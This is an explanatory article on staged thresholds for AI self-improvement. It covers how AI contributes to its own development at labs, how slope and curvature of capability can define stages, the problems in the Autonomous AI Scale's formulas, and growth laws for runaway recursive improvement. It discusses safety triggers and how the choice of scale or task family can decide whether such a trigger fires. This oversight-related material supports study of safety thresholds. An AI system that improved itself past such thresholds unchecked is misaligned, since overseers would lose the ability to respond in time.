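# Staged thresholds for AI self-improvement: how they are defined, set and verified

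## What is a staged threshold for AI self-improvement?

A staged threshold for AI self-improvement is one of a series of stated conditions, each marking a higher degree of self-improvement and carrying a consequence. Self-improvement here means an AI system's contribution to making itself or its successors more capable, whether or not people also take part. For example, if AI doubles the pace of a company's research, the company might have to tighten security or halt training until an outside body has looked at the evidence.

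AI's contribution to its own development grows gradually, and there is no single day when it goes from helping its developers to improving itself. Anyone who wants to react to this change therefore has to choose points along the way in advance and say how to recognize them.

### How AI takes part in AI research

Building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's researchers into six phases, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analyzing results, and communicating them. AI is used more in some of these phases than in others.

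AI self-improvement has gone furthest in code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity.

Experiments come next. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise, which is to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. However, people set the goal and the measure beforehand, and the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has.

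AI is weakest at choosing directions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had wandered off course and showed various models only the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. The best model beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. That comparison favors the models because Anthropic had picked moments where the person's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers at OpenAI described a similar pattern in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage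 of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's September model. Some of them said they had worked out ideas for its November successor in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant.

These contributions can form a loop. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* describes how a company hands a share of the coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner; that model takes on more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Not every improvement feeds the loop. Turing Post's test is whether the gains make the next round of research more effective. Getting better at finding bugs in training code might meet that test, but getting better at translating novels would not.

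### Assistance, automation and acceleration

Discussions of self-improvement often run three different things together.

AI assists research when people direct the work and use AI to do parts of it faster. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called scientists' reported productivity gains from such assistance "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from an AI system updating its own code with no one involved (Fortune, 2025).

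AI automates research when a system completes a research task by itself, and automation also has degrees. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. The intern still needs a good deal of help. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

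Progress speeds itself up when each gain in capability makes further gains come faster, regardless of who does the work.

AI can speed up AI research long before it fully automates the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, and human researchers remained in control. A threshold set at full automation would miss this kind of acceleration. METR (2026) had raised that objection in May in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report.

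Automation can also fall short of self-acceleration. Suppose that coding and experiments take up 80 percent of a project's time, and AI cuts that time to nothing. The other 20 percent remains, so the project runs five times as fast, and further gains in coding skill can't speed it up any more. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A laboratory that reaches the limit works faster than before, but its progress stops accelerating. Anthropic reports having already run into the limit when human review of code became the new bottleneck.

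The usual term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), obscures these differences. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, while Altman applied it, with a qualifier, to AI assistance as well. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, but this denied only the most autonomous form.

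### Level, slope and curvature

A level is a score at one moment. Slope is the gain in measured capability per unit of time or resource used, and curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. These correspond to a car's position, speed and acceleration. The table gives invented test scores for four AI systems at the end of four successive quarters.

| System | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Latest slope (points per quarter) | Curvature (change in slope each quarter) |
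|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 15 | +5 |
| D | 30 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 5 | −5 |

All four systems are at 60 in the last quarter, but A has stopped improving, B is improving steadily, C's improvement is speeding up and D's is slowing down. A tester who saw only the last quarter's column would rate them equal. A tester who also knew the total gain would still not be able to tell B, C and D apart, since each rose by 30 points.

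Published figures often don't provide everything this kind of reading needs. Infobae reports that OpenAI estimated its agents succeeded at 23 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and at 46 percent in October. The October figure is a level, and the two figures together give a slope of a little more than 3 percentage points a month, but calculating curvature takes at least three measurements. OpenAI also warned that part of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers choose to give the agents, so the slope is uncertain.

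Whether slope is measured over time or per unit of resource also matters. Suppose the developer of system C spent $5 million between the first two readings, $10 million before the next and $15 million before the last, so that each million bought one point. C's score then accelerates over time only because spending rises, while its slope per dollar stays constant. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines slope per unit of resource because a slope over time mixes efficiency with the pace of spending.

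So a level alone cannot show self-improvement. A high score on research tasks shows that a system could contribute to AI research, not that it has contributed or changed the pace of research. Human researchers with more chips could have built a system with the same score. Slope and curvature measure change, but not its cause. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up caused by AI's own work rather than by more chips, money or staff.

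### Why one kind of task is not enough

A task family is a group of similar test tasks, such as software repair or experiment design, that testers score together. Results can differ widely between families. According to Infobae, OpenAI's agents complete without help 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, 35 percent of assignments to launch them, and 25 percent of those that involve writing code for inference systems (the software that runs a finished model). Someone who tested only monitoring would overestimate how much of the work the agents can do on their own.

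Research depends on the weak steps as much as the strong ones. OpenAI says a failure at any step in its own process can hold up the entire loop. A single family of tests is also easy to train for, so a steep rise in scores may reflect practice at the test. And a single test stops measuring improvement once scores reach its ceiling. According to Anthropic, success on CORE-Bench, which measures whether a model can reproduce published research from the original code and data, went from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

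Chojecki addresses this by requiring at least five tasks in each family and setting a separate minimum average score for each family. A family counts as covered only when its average reaches that minimum, so excellent software repair cannot make up for poor experiment design.

### Two uses, two burdens of proof

People use a threshold for two purposes. The first is to certify that a system has reached a stage. OpenAI did this, using its own measurements, when it announced its research intern. The second is to make a safety decision about whether development may continue past the stage, and with what safeguards.

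Either can lead to a false alarm, which is declaring a threshold crossed when it has not been, or a missed crossing, which is failing to declare it crossed when it has been.

A certifier assumes that the system has not reached the stage until someone proves that it has. The main error to avoid is a false alarm, because investors or governments may then act on a capability that does not exist. In a safety decision, a developer that wants to continue without new safeguards may instead have to prove that its system has *not* crossed the threshold. The dangerous error is then a missed crossing, which leaves a more capable system under protections meant for a weaker one. A safety rule could also require proof of a crossing before new safeguards apply, but then every gap in the evidence would favor continuing without them.

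Sometimes the evidence cannot prove either that a threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a threshold were set at 2 on that measure, the interval would include values on both sides of it, so a certifier could not announce a crossing and the developer could not claim to be below the threshold.

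Something close to this happened in August 2026. Anthropic has a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report that month acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less firm, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*: Anthropic's best estimate there was slightly under 2, and the company suspected that even this was an overestimate, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, yet found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. As a refusal to certify, Anthropic's public statement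 holds up. It is a much weaker basis for holding back safeguards, given what the company itself considered plausible. (Low risk and a crossed threshold are compatible, since the point of an early warning is to come before the danger.)

METR's review in May shows what it takes to demonstrate that a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a "no", since a missing answer is not evidence that the model lacks a capability. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the work in key domains. Nobody can be completely certain that a model is below a threshold, so a workable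 safety rule has to state how much doubt is acceptable.

The reversal also changes what counts as a strict threshold. Requiring gains in every task family protects a certifier from false alarms, but it makes a safety trigger lax because safeguards don't start until the slowest family shows gains. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, criticizes OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement as too permissive on these grounds.

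The use of staged thresholds for certification grew out of capability ladders, such as the five levels that OpenAI set out in July 2024. According to Fortune (2024), these included human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention and, at the top, AI that does the work of an organization. Such ladders usually described their stages in prose that nobody could test. Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale is an attempt to replace the prose with numerical conditions, including conditions on slope. The use of staged thresholds in safety decisions grew out of developers' if-then commitments, which are promises to put particular safeguards in place if a model reaches a particular capability. One example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks self-improvement alongside biological, chemical and cyber capabilities.

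## How can slope and curvature define the stages?

The Autonomous AI (AAI) Scale, which Chojecki published in November 2025, is the most explicit proposal so far for including slope and curvature in the definition of a stage. It runs from AAI-0, fixed automation such as a script that fills in forms, to AAI-5, superintelligence. AAI-1 covers language models that use tools. A system has to improve itself to reach AAI-2, and the conditions for higher levels are harder to meet.

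The scale comes from a single-author preprint, and the numbers in its worked examples are synthetic. OWA-Bench, the set of tests that would supply real scores, exists only as a description of the tasks it should contain, and Chojecki makes no claims about where actual systems fall on the scale. But the formulas are exact enough to check, and checking them reveals several problems that would affect any attempt to define a stage by acceleration.

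### One number for capability

Slope and curvature describe how a quantity changes, and Chojecki's scale applies them to the AAI-Index, a number between 0 and 1 that combines ten scores, called axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination among agents, physical action, accuracy of stated probabilities, and output per dollar. A tester measures each axis on a fixed set of tasks and picks two anchors, a strong existing baseline and a target such as an expert team's performance. A result at the baseline scores 0, a result at the target scores 1, and a result halfway between scores 0.5.

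The index is the weighted geometric mean of the axis scores:

C = exp[ Σ(w · ln x) / Σw ]

Here x is an axis score and w is its weight. Self-revision has a weight of 1.5, physical action has 0.5 (software agents can skip it), and every other axis has 1. A geometric mean penalizes uneven profiles. For example, two equally weighted axes at 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3. A zero on any axis makes the index zero.

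One synthetic example, an "agentic LLM", breaks this rule. It has a self-revision score of zero and an index of 0.40, but the formula gives zero. A companion paper, *Psychometric Tests for AI Agents and Their Moduli Space* (2025), repeats the geometric mean, so the mistake is probably in the example. Even so, the formula causes a problem for AAI-1 systems, which have zero self-revision by definition and therefore an index of zero however good they are at everything else. If the example system's self-revision score rose from 0 to 0.01, its index would jump from 0 to 0.23. A slope measured across that jump would be a poor guide to how fast the system was improving.

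### Estimating slope and curvature

Chojecki defines slope as the gain in the index per unit of agent-initiated resource, meaning resources that the system itself puts to use:

slope = dC/dR

R is the total cost so far, in a single unit. If the index C rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the system spends $10,000, the slope is 0.006 per thousand dollars. Curvature is d²C/dR², which is positive if the next $10,000 adds more than 0.06 and negative if it adds less.

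The index can't go above 1, so gains have to shrink as a system nears the top. For this reason Chojecki also measures slope and curvature on a link scale, which is a transformed score with no such ceiling. There are two options:

- **Log-odds:** ln(C / (1 − C)). This is the logarithm of the ratio between the score and the shortfall. Scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99 become 0, 2.20 and 4.60.
- **Surprisal:** −ln(1 − C). This depends only on the shortfall, and each equal step removes the same share of it. The same scores become 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61.

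The two scales almost agree near the top, but they differ a lot in the middle and near the bottom.

Daily readings are noisy, so the tester doesn't just subtract one from the next. Chojecki fits a parabola to the readings around a chosen point:

y ≈ β₀ + β₁(R − R̄) + ½β₂(R − R̄)²

In this equation, y is the transformed score and R̄ is the amount of resource at the chosen point. The fitted β₁ is the slope there and β₂ is the curvature. The fit is local, so readings close to R̄ count for more than distant ones. With three evenly spaced readings, the parabola passes through all of them, and if each resource step counts as one unit, the curvature is the second gain minus the first. Three readings are too few to estimate the noise, so a real test needs many more, along with the bootstrap confidence intervals that Chojecki asks for.

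The tester also has to choose how wide a stretch of readings to use. Estimates from a narrow stretch are sensitive to noise, while a wide stretch can average a recent speed-up with an earlier slow period.

### The conditions for each level

The table lists the main conditions, which Chojecki calls gates. A "step" is a fixed rise in the index on a link scale.

| Level | Slope | Curvature and steps | Other conditions |
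|---|---|---|---|
| AAI-2, self-improving AI | Above zero for at least 7 days in a row, in at least 1 family | Optional: report curvature, whatever its sign | Some self-revision; passes the maintenance test |
| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | At or above a published minimum in several families | Optional: at least 95% probability that curvature is zero or higher, in at least 2 families; 1 step up | Planning 0.7; coordination 0.5; project memory over 30 days; adds a new kind of tool |
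| AAI-4, full AGI | At or above the minimum across domains, sustained | Optional: curvature no lower than a small negative limit in every family; 2 steps up | Professional-level results in every family; planning 0.9; coordination 0.7 |
| AAI-5, superintelligence | No minimum | Required: curvature zero or higher in at least 80% of families, and no lower than the negative limit in the rest; 2 steps above AAI-4 | Clear lead over expert teams in every family; coordination 0.9 |

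In the maintenance test, testers change the interfaces and software libraries that the system relies on, and nobody may repair it. To reach AAI-2, the system must keep at least 80 percent of its starting index for seven days (14 for robots), so one that starts at 0.50 must not fall below 0.40. The test screens out gains that disappear with the next software update. AAI-3 adds an expansion test, in which the system must find and install a new kind of tool and do better on tasks that need it, and the gain must disappear when testers remove the tool.

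Chojecki illustrates AAI-2 with an invented system whose index rises by 0.007 per unit of resource for nine days in a row. It also keeps 86 percent of its index through the maintenance test, so it qualifies.

Some of the conditions are not fully specified. Only AAI-2 has a stated number of days for the slope. AAI-3 requires a sufficient slope in "multi-domain" work but doesn't define how many families that means, although a later list suggests two. AAI-5 has no minimum slope. Since flat scores have zero curvature, a system that had stopped improving would meet the curvature condition for superintelligence, and only a separate requirement for frequent innovations would be likely to exclude it.

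The official definitions of AAI-2, AAI-3 and AAI-4 use slope alone. Chojecki offers curvature conditions for these stages "for interested readers" but keeps the original definitions. Only AAI-5 requires a system to meet a curvature condition.

The paper also gives contradictory optional conditions. One passage requires a 95 percent probability of non-negative curvature in two families for AAI-3. A later list of milestones leaves curvature unconstrained for a system that sustains AAI-3, and gives a 90 percent probability of non-negative curvature in two families as a sign of readiness for AAI-4. The milestones could be read as a companion to the original definitions, which don't use curvature at AAI-3 either, but the 90 percent condition matches nothing in either definition of AAI-4. Anyone who claims AAI-3 under this scale would have to say which passage they were following.

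The optional conditions also get easier in one respect between AAI-3 and AAI-4. AAI-3 requires the tester to be confident that improvement isn't slowing in at least two families, while AAI-4 allows mild slowing in all of them. The tester checks the levels from the highest down and assigns the first one whose conditions the system meets, so a system with a slightly falling slope could qualify as AAI-4 without ever having qualified as AAI-3. This would matter little for a certificate, but if a safety rule attached safeguards to each level separately, the system could reach AAI-4 without triggering the AAI-3 safeguards.

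### The fixed step between levels

Chojecki wants each level to be exponentially harder than the one before. The optional conditions add a fixed amount on a link scale instead of multiplying the index, because the index can't go above 1.

A system with an index of 0.50 falls short of 1 by 0.50. A surprisal step that divides this shortfall by e (about 2.718) leaves 0.184, so the system has to reach 0.816. Second and third steps would take it to 0.932 and 0.975. If the tester used log-odds instead and multiplied the odds by e at each step, the three targets would be 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953.

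The number of steps is also uncertain. The optional conditions for AAI-4 call for two, while a separate list of sufficient conditions calls for one. For a system that entered AAI-3 at 0.816, the target would be 0.975 with two steps and 0.932 with one.

Either target could conflict with the rest of the scale. Chojecki gives default minimum scores for each axis. Without physical action, these imply an index of about 0.60 for a system that just meets the AAI-3 minimums and 0.79 for one that just meets those for AAI-4. If each step shrinks the shortfall from 1 by a factor of e, one step from 0.60 leads to 0.85, so a system could meet every axis minimum for AAI-4 and still miss the step. Chojecki uses e only as an illustration and leaves testers to publish the factor beforehand. A factor just under 2 would make a single step agree with the axis minimums.

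### How the scale changes the answer

Whether a system appears to be speeding up can depend on the choice of scale. The next table shows the first and second gains on each scale for three series of scores, each measured at equal increases in resources.

| Scores | Raw gains | Log-odds gains | Surprisal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.100, 0.100 (steady) | 0.405, 0.442 (speeding up) | 0.223, 0.288 (speeding up) |
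| 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.100, 0.100 (steady) | 0.539, 0.442 (slowing down) | 0.134, 0.154 (speeding up) |
| 0.50, 0.65, 0.755 | 0.150, 0.105 (slowing down) | 0.619, 0.506 (slowing down) | 0.357, 0.357 (steady) |

The system that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 is improving steadily, slowing down or speeding up, depending on the column. This disagreement isn't due to measurement error, and more data wouldn't resolve it.

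Calculus explains the pattern. Write C′ for the raw slope and C″ for the raw curvature. On a link scale, the sign of the curvature is the sign of

C″ + k · (C′)²

where k is 1/(1 − C) for surprisal and 1/(1 − C) − 1/C for log-odds. For surprisal, k is always positive, so any steady raw rise counts as acceleration. For log-odds, k is negative below 0.50 and positive above it, so a steady raw rise counts as slowing down in the lower half and speeding up in the upper half.

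The log-odds value of k is also always the smaller of the two, so any rise that accelerates in log-odds accelerates in surprisal too, but a rise can accelerate in surprisal without accelerating in log-odds. Someone certifying that a system has reached a stage can therefore reduce false alarms by requiring acceleration in log-odds, while a safety rule can reduce missed crossings by responding to acceleration in surprisal.

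The 95 percent condition is better suited to certification than to safety. If a system improves at a steady rate and the readings are noisy, the estimated curvature is about as likely to be positive as negative, and the system fails the condition. A system that is speeding up also fails if there are too few readings to show it. Failing is therefore poor evidence that improvement *isn't* speeding up. A developer that wanted to continue without new safeguards would need to show, with high confidence, that curvature is below a stated limit.

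Real measurements have the same problem. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares two popular charts of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, rises in a fairly straight line. METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, curves steeply upward. The essay argues that the charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes. On METR's tasks, each gain of about 6 percentage points in the raw score corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in the score becomes exponential growth in the horizon.

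Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If the time horizon measured capability directly, this single update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before it, which is a strange conclusion. The essay suggests that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the exponential growth would come from the unit of measurement rather than from AI capability. The essay acknowledges that the numbers also fit the opposite reading, in which time is the proper unit and AI really is improving exponentially.

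*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a follow-up paper, makes this difficulty more serious for the AAI Scale. It treats two sets of tests as equivalent if they differ only in certain ways, including any rescoring that preserves the order of results. Both link scales are rescorings of this kind. A rising score still rises after such a change, so "the slope is above zero" remains true, but "the slope is above 0.01" and "the slope is increasing" may not. Under that definition of equivalence, AAI-2's slope condition describes the system, while curvature depends partly on the testers' choice of scoring scale.

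### Why use a link scale at all?

None of this makes the raw scale neutral. It is one more choice, and often a bad one near the ceiling.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), for example, measures how well AI agents speed up software and rewards them according to the share of running time saved. Code that runs twice as fast earns 0.50, four times as fast earns 0.75 and eight times as fast earns 0.875. An agent that doubled the speed at every attempt would seem to be making less progress each time, because its raw gains would shrink from 0.25 to 0.125. On the surprisal scale the gains are equal, because the surprisal of this reward is the logarithm of the speedup, so this link scale recovers the quantity a programmer would care about.

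Some empirical evidence also supports using log-odds. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) compared a logistic curve, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale, with a straight line fitted to the raw scores. Both were used to predict how scores rise with the time a model spends on a task. The logistic curve had a typical error of 2.50 points, against 2.83 for the straight line, and did better in eight of ten task categories. On a logistic curve, the same underlying progress produces raw gains in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is the current score. This product is 0.25 at a score of 0.50 but 0.09 at 0.90, so raw gains would shrink by almost two thirds between those scores even if underlying progress had not slowed.

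A link scale also allows comparisons between models that took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a logistic curve to place models and benchmarks on one line, where the distance between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty determines the model's score. The paper acknowledges that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, but uses one for simplicity.

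These are good reasons to use a link scale, but they don't determine which one to use. *EdgeBench* (2026), which studied how agents' scores grow as they learn from an environment, found that several S-shaped curves fit its data almost equally well. It chose a logistic curve because of the mechanism it implies, in which growth depends on both what an agent has already unlocked and what remains. Surprisal corresponds to a different mechanism, in which each unit of effort removes a fixed share of the remaining failures and earlier success gives no extra help.

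If growth per unit of resource followed *EdgeBench*'s rule, a system's existing abilities would help it gain new ones, but its curvature in log-odds would be zero. A test of self-improvement that looks for curvature in log-odds would therefore not detect this feedback, because the baseline already includes it.

The right scale may also depend on what the score is for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that the gap between more and less capable models keeps growing if people value each tenfold reduction in errors, but that weaker models catch up if near-perfect accuracy on a fixed test is enough. An agent that works unattended for weeks is closer to the first case because it has many chances to make a ruinous mistake, so an improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 could matter more than the raw difference of 0.009 suggests.

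### What to fix in advance

Since the data don't determine the scale, testers have to choose it before they see the scores. Otherwise, a company can report surprisal to announce a milestone or log-odds to avoid a safety trigger, and the arithmetic will be correct either way. When *Accelerate Bench* tried other ways of scoring its results, GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview stayed in the top two places and Hy3 stayed last, but the agents in between changed order. Rescoring can affect curvature more easily than a ranking, because it can change the sign of the curvature without changing the order of any scores.

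Chojecki asks testers to publish the link scale, the step size, the stretch of readings used for the fit, and the full series of scores and costs. They must also keep the anchors for each axis fixed during a testing period and publish the negative limit on curvature beforehand. Chojecki suggests no default value for this limit.

The definitions of AAI-3 and AAI-4 apply the minimum slope to the raw index, but the milestone list uses the same symbol for a minimum slope on a link scale, such as log-odds. Slopes in log-odds are always at least four times as steep as raw slopes. A raw slope of 0.01 becomes 0.04 when the index is 0.50, and 0.11 when the index is 0.90. If a tester published a minimum of 0.03 without naming the scale, a system with that raw slope would fail if the minimum applied to the raw index but pass if it applied to log-odds.

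### Which task families, and with what weights?

Whether a test shows AI progress accelerating or stalling can depend on the tasks it contains. *CurveShift* (2026) sorted METR's tasks by how long they take people and compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the shortest tasks, the yearly gain in success rate fell from about 10 percentage points to roughly 0. On tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, it rose from 6 points to 37, and on tasks of over four hours, from 0.3 to 21.

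*CurveShift* attributes most of this pattern to the way the tasks are measured. As overall ability rises, each family of tasks goes from too hard to informative to too easy, and its slope rises and then falls. Acceleration in two families may therefore mean only that both are in the steep part of the curve. A link scale corrects for some of this, but only if its shape suits each family. It is safer for testers to choose families with a wide range of difficulty and keep the mix constant.

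The number of families also affects how easily the conditions are met. AAI-3's optional condition calls for acceleration in at least two families, however many there are. If progress is steady and each family independently has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that two or more pass is about 2 percent with five families and about 26 percent with twenty. AAI-4 requires every family to pass, so adding families makes its condition harder to meet. A developer that controls the list of families therefore has some control over both results.

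The conditions also refer to the slope *per family*, but the scale defines slope as the change in the whole index. One of the index's axes, generality, is the share of families in which a system reaches the required average score. For a single family that share can only be 0 or 1, and if it is 0, so is the index. A tester would need a score other than the index for each family, such as its average quality, and the November paper doesn't say which to use.

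In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki replaces the single index with a separate score for each family, taken from the set of tests on which the system does worst. This solves the single-family problem and removes the need for weights. But the paper measures slope over time instead of resources, has no curvature condition, and changes what the levels mean. AAI-2 meant a self-improving system in November, but in the December version it means a broadly capable assistant, and self-improvement appears only at AAI-4. A claim that a system has "reached AAI-2" is therefore ambiguous without a reference to the paper that defines the level.

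Where the index does use weights, they can reverse the sign of curvature. In an index with only two axes, planning might speed up, going from 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.65, while memory slows down, going from 0.40 to 0.60 to 0.70. With equal weights, the index gains 0.148 and then 0.127, so it slows down. If planning counts double, the index gains 0.131 and then 0.135, so it speeds up, even though the system has done the same things. Chojecki uses weights that differ by more than two to one, with self-revision counting three times as much as physical action.

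### Which resource?

A slope per unit of resource is only as clear as the definition of the resource. In principle, Chojecki counts agent-initiated resources, but the formal definition adds up the resources used by everything run during the period, including human operators' minutes. Another passage says that testers should exclude human labels and manual repairs.

The difference matters most when people do much of the work. Suppose that engineers spend a month helping a system to improve. If testers count that time as a resource, the improvement appears to take a lot of resources and the slope is low. If they leave the time out but keep the resulting gains, the system appears to have improved by itself with few resources. To isolate the system's own contribution, testers would have to record human and machine effort separately and also work out which gains came from each, which is much harder.

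Price changes can also affect the curvature. If a system gains 0.05 for every thousand hours of chip time, and the price of chip time halves, its slope per dollar doubles. The index would then show positive curvature even though the system had become no better at improving itself. Chip hours avoid this problem but don't account for improvements in the chips. The slope per dollar may still be useful for safety decisions, because cheaper improvement can bring a dangerous capability sooner, whatever made it cheaper.

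Measuring the slope over time instead can reverse the result. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up over time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, if the amount of work grows fast enough. It cites research by Bloom and colleagues, who found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries. A company whose slope per dollar was falling could still reach a dangerous capability early by spending more, so a safety rule needs the slope over time as well.

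Chojecki gives a formula for converting curvature over time into curvature per unit of resource when spending records are poor, but it wrongly divides the first term by the rate of spending instead of the square of that rate. For example, an index might be rising by 0.10 a month, with that rise growing by 0.02 each month, while spending is $2 million a month and growing by $0.5 million each month. The published formula gives a curvature of +0.00375, which would mean that improvement per dollar is increasing. The correct value is −0.00125, which means that it is decreasing.

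### Stages without curvature

Other recent proposals test for self-improvement more directly. The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* is whether a system helps build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. The paper counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one system to the next.

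*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots and similar systems, defines its four levels by the kind of evidence available. At L0, a system adapts during a task but loses the adaptation at the next reset. At L1, the gain carries over to later attempts. At L2, the system changes part of its own improvement process, and the change continues to govern later updates. At L3, a controlled comparison shows that the changed process improves the system's later learning. A robot could satisfy L3 even if its scores were rising more and more slowly, as long as the new process still beat the old one under the same conditions.

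The two approaches can also disagree when a system meets every slope and curvature condition for AAI-3 without having changed how it learns. This might happen because its tasks had reached the steep part of the curve or because chips had become cheaper. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that improvement has begun to amplify itself.

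## When would improvement start to feed on itself?

Improvement feeds on itself when a more capable system improves faster because it is more capable. The simplest formula for this is

dI/dt = a · I^p

In the growth law dI/dt = aI^p, I is capability, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and a is a positive constant. The exponent p measures the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, a more capable system improves no faster than a less capable one. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement, and if p is 2, it quadruples the speed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use this law to work out when AI progress could run away, which they define mainly as capability going to infinity by a finite date.

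### What the exponent decides

Under this law, the curvature over time is a²·p·I^(2p−1), which is positive for every p above 0. Capability therefore curves upward even when the feedback is weak. With p = 1/2, solving the equation gives

I = (√I₀ + a·t/2)²

where I₀ is the starting capability and t is time. Capability grows with the square of time, like the distance a stone falls. It speeds up forever but never runs away.

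The table compares three exponents, starting from a capability of 1 with a = 0.2 per year. The percentages are growth over the previous year.

| Year | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 (21%) | 1.22 (22%) | 1.25 (25%) |
| 2 | 1.44 (19%) | 1.49 (22%) | 1.67 (33%) |
| 3 | 1.69 (17%) | 1.82 (22%) | 2.50 (50%) |
| 4 | 1.96 (16%) | 2.23 (22%) | 5.00 (100%) |
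| 5 | 2.25 (15%) | 2.72 (22%) | infinite |

The yearly gains get larger in every column, so a tester looking for upward curvature would find it in all three. The columns differ in their percentage growth rate, which falls when p is below 1, stays constant when p is 1 (exponential growth) and rises when p is above 1.

Only an exponent above 1 produces a runaway, at time I₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), which is five years in the last column. The first doubling there takes 2.5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. No real system would become infinitely capable, because growth would stop following this law once it reached limits on power, memory or bandwidth, which Jafari and colleagues also consider.

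After one year, the three systems are at 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25, so a measurement error of a few percent would hide the difference between a system that will never reach runaway growth and one that will reach it in four years.

As the previous section showed, the sign of curvature depends on the scale. The growth law helps with this problem because the curvature of the logarithm of I is a²·(p−1)·I^(2p−2), which changes sign exactly at p = 1. A tester who trusted the underlying measure of capability could therefore plot its logarithm and look for an upward bend.

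That trust is hard to justify. Adding a constant to every score changes the estimated exponent, although Jafari and colleagues claim that the estimate doesn't depend on how testers rescale the scores. For example, if capability is 10 and a tester adds 10 to every score, an exponent of 0.6 becomes 1.2 at that point. Their recommended scale also has a maximum, because it measures how far a model's errors have fallen toward a floor that no system can beat. Capability on that scale therefore can't go to infinity, however strong the feedback is.

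### Breaking the exponent into feedback loops

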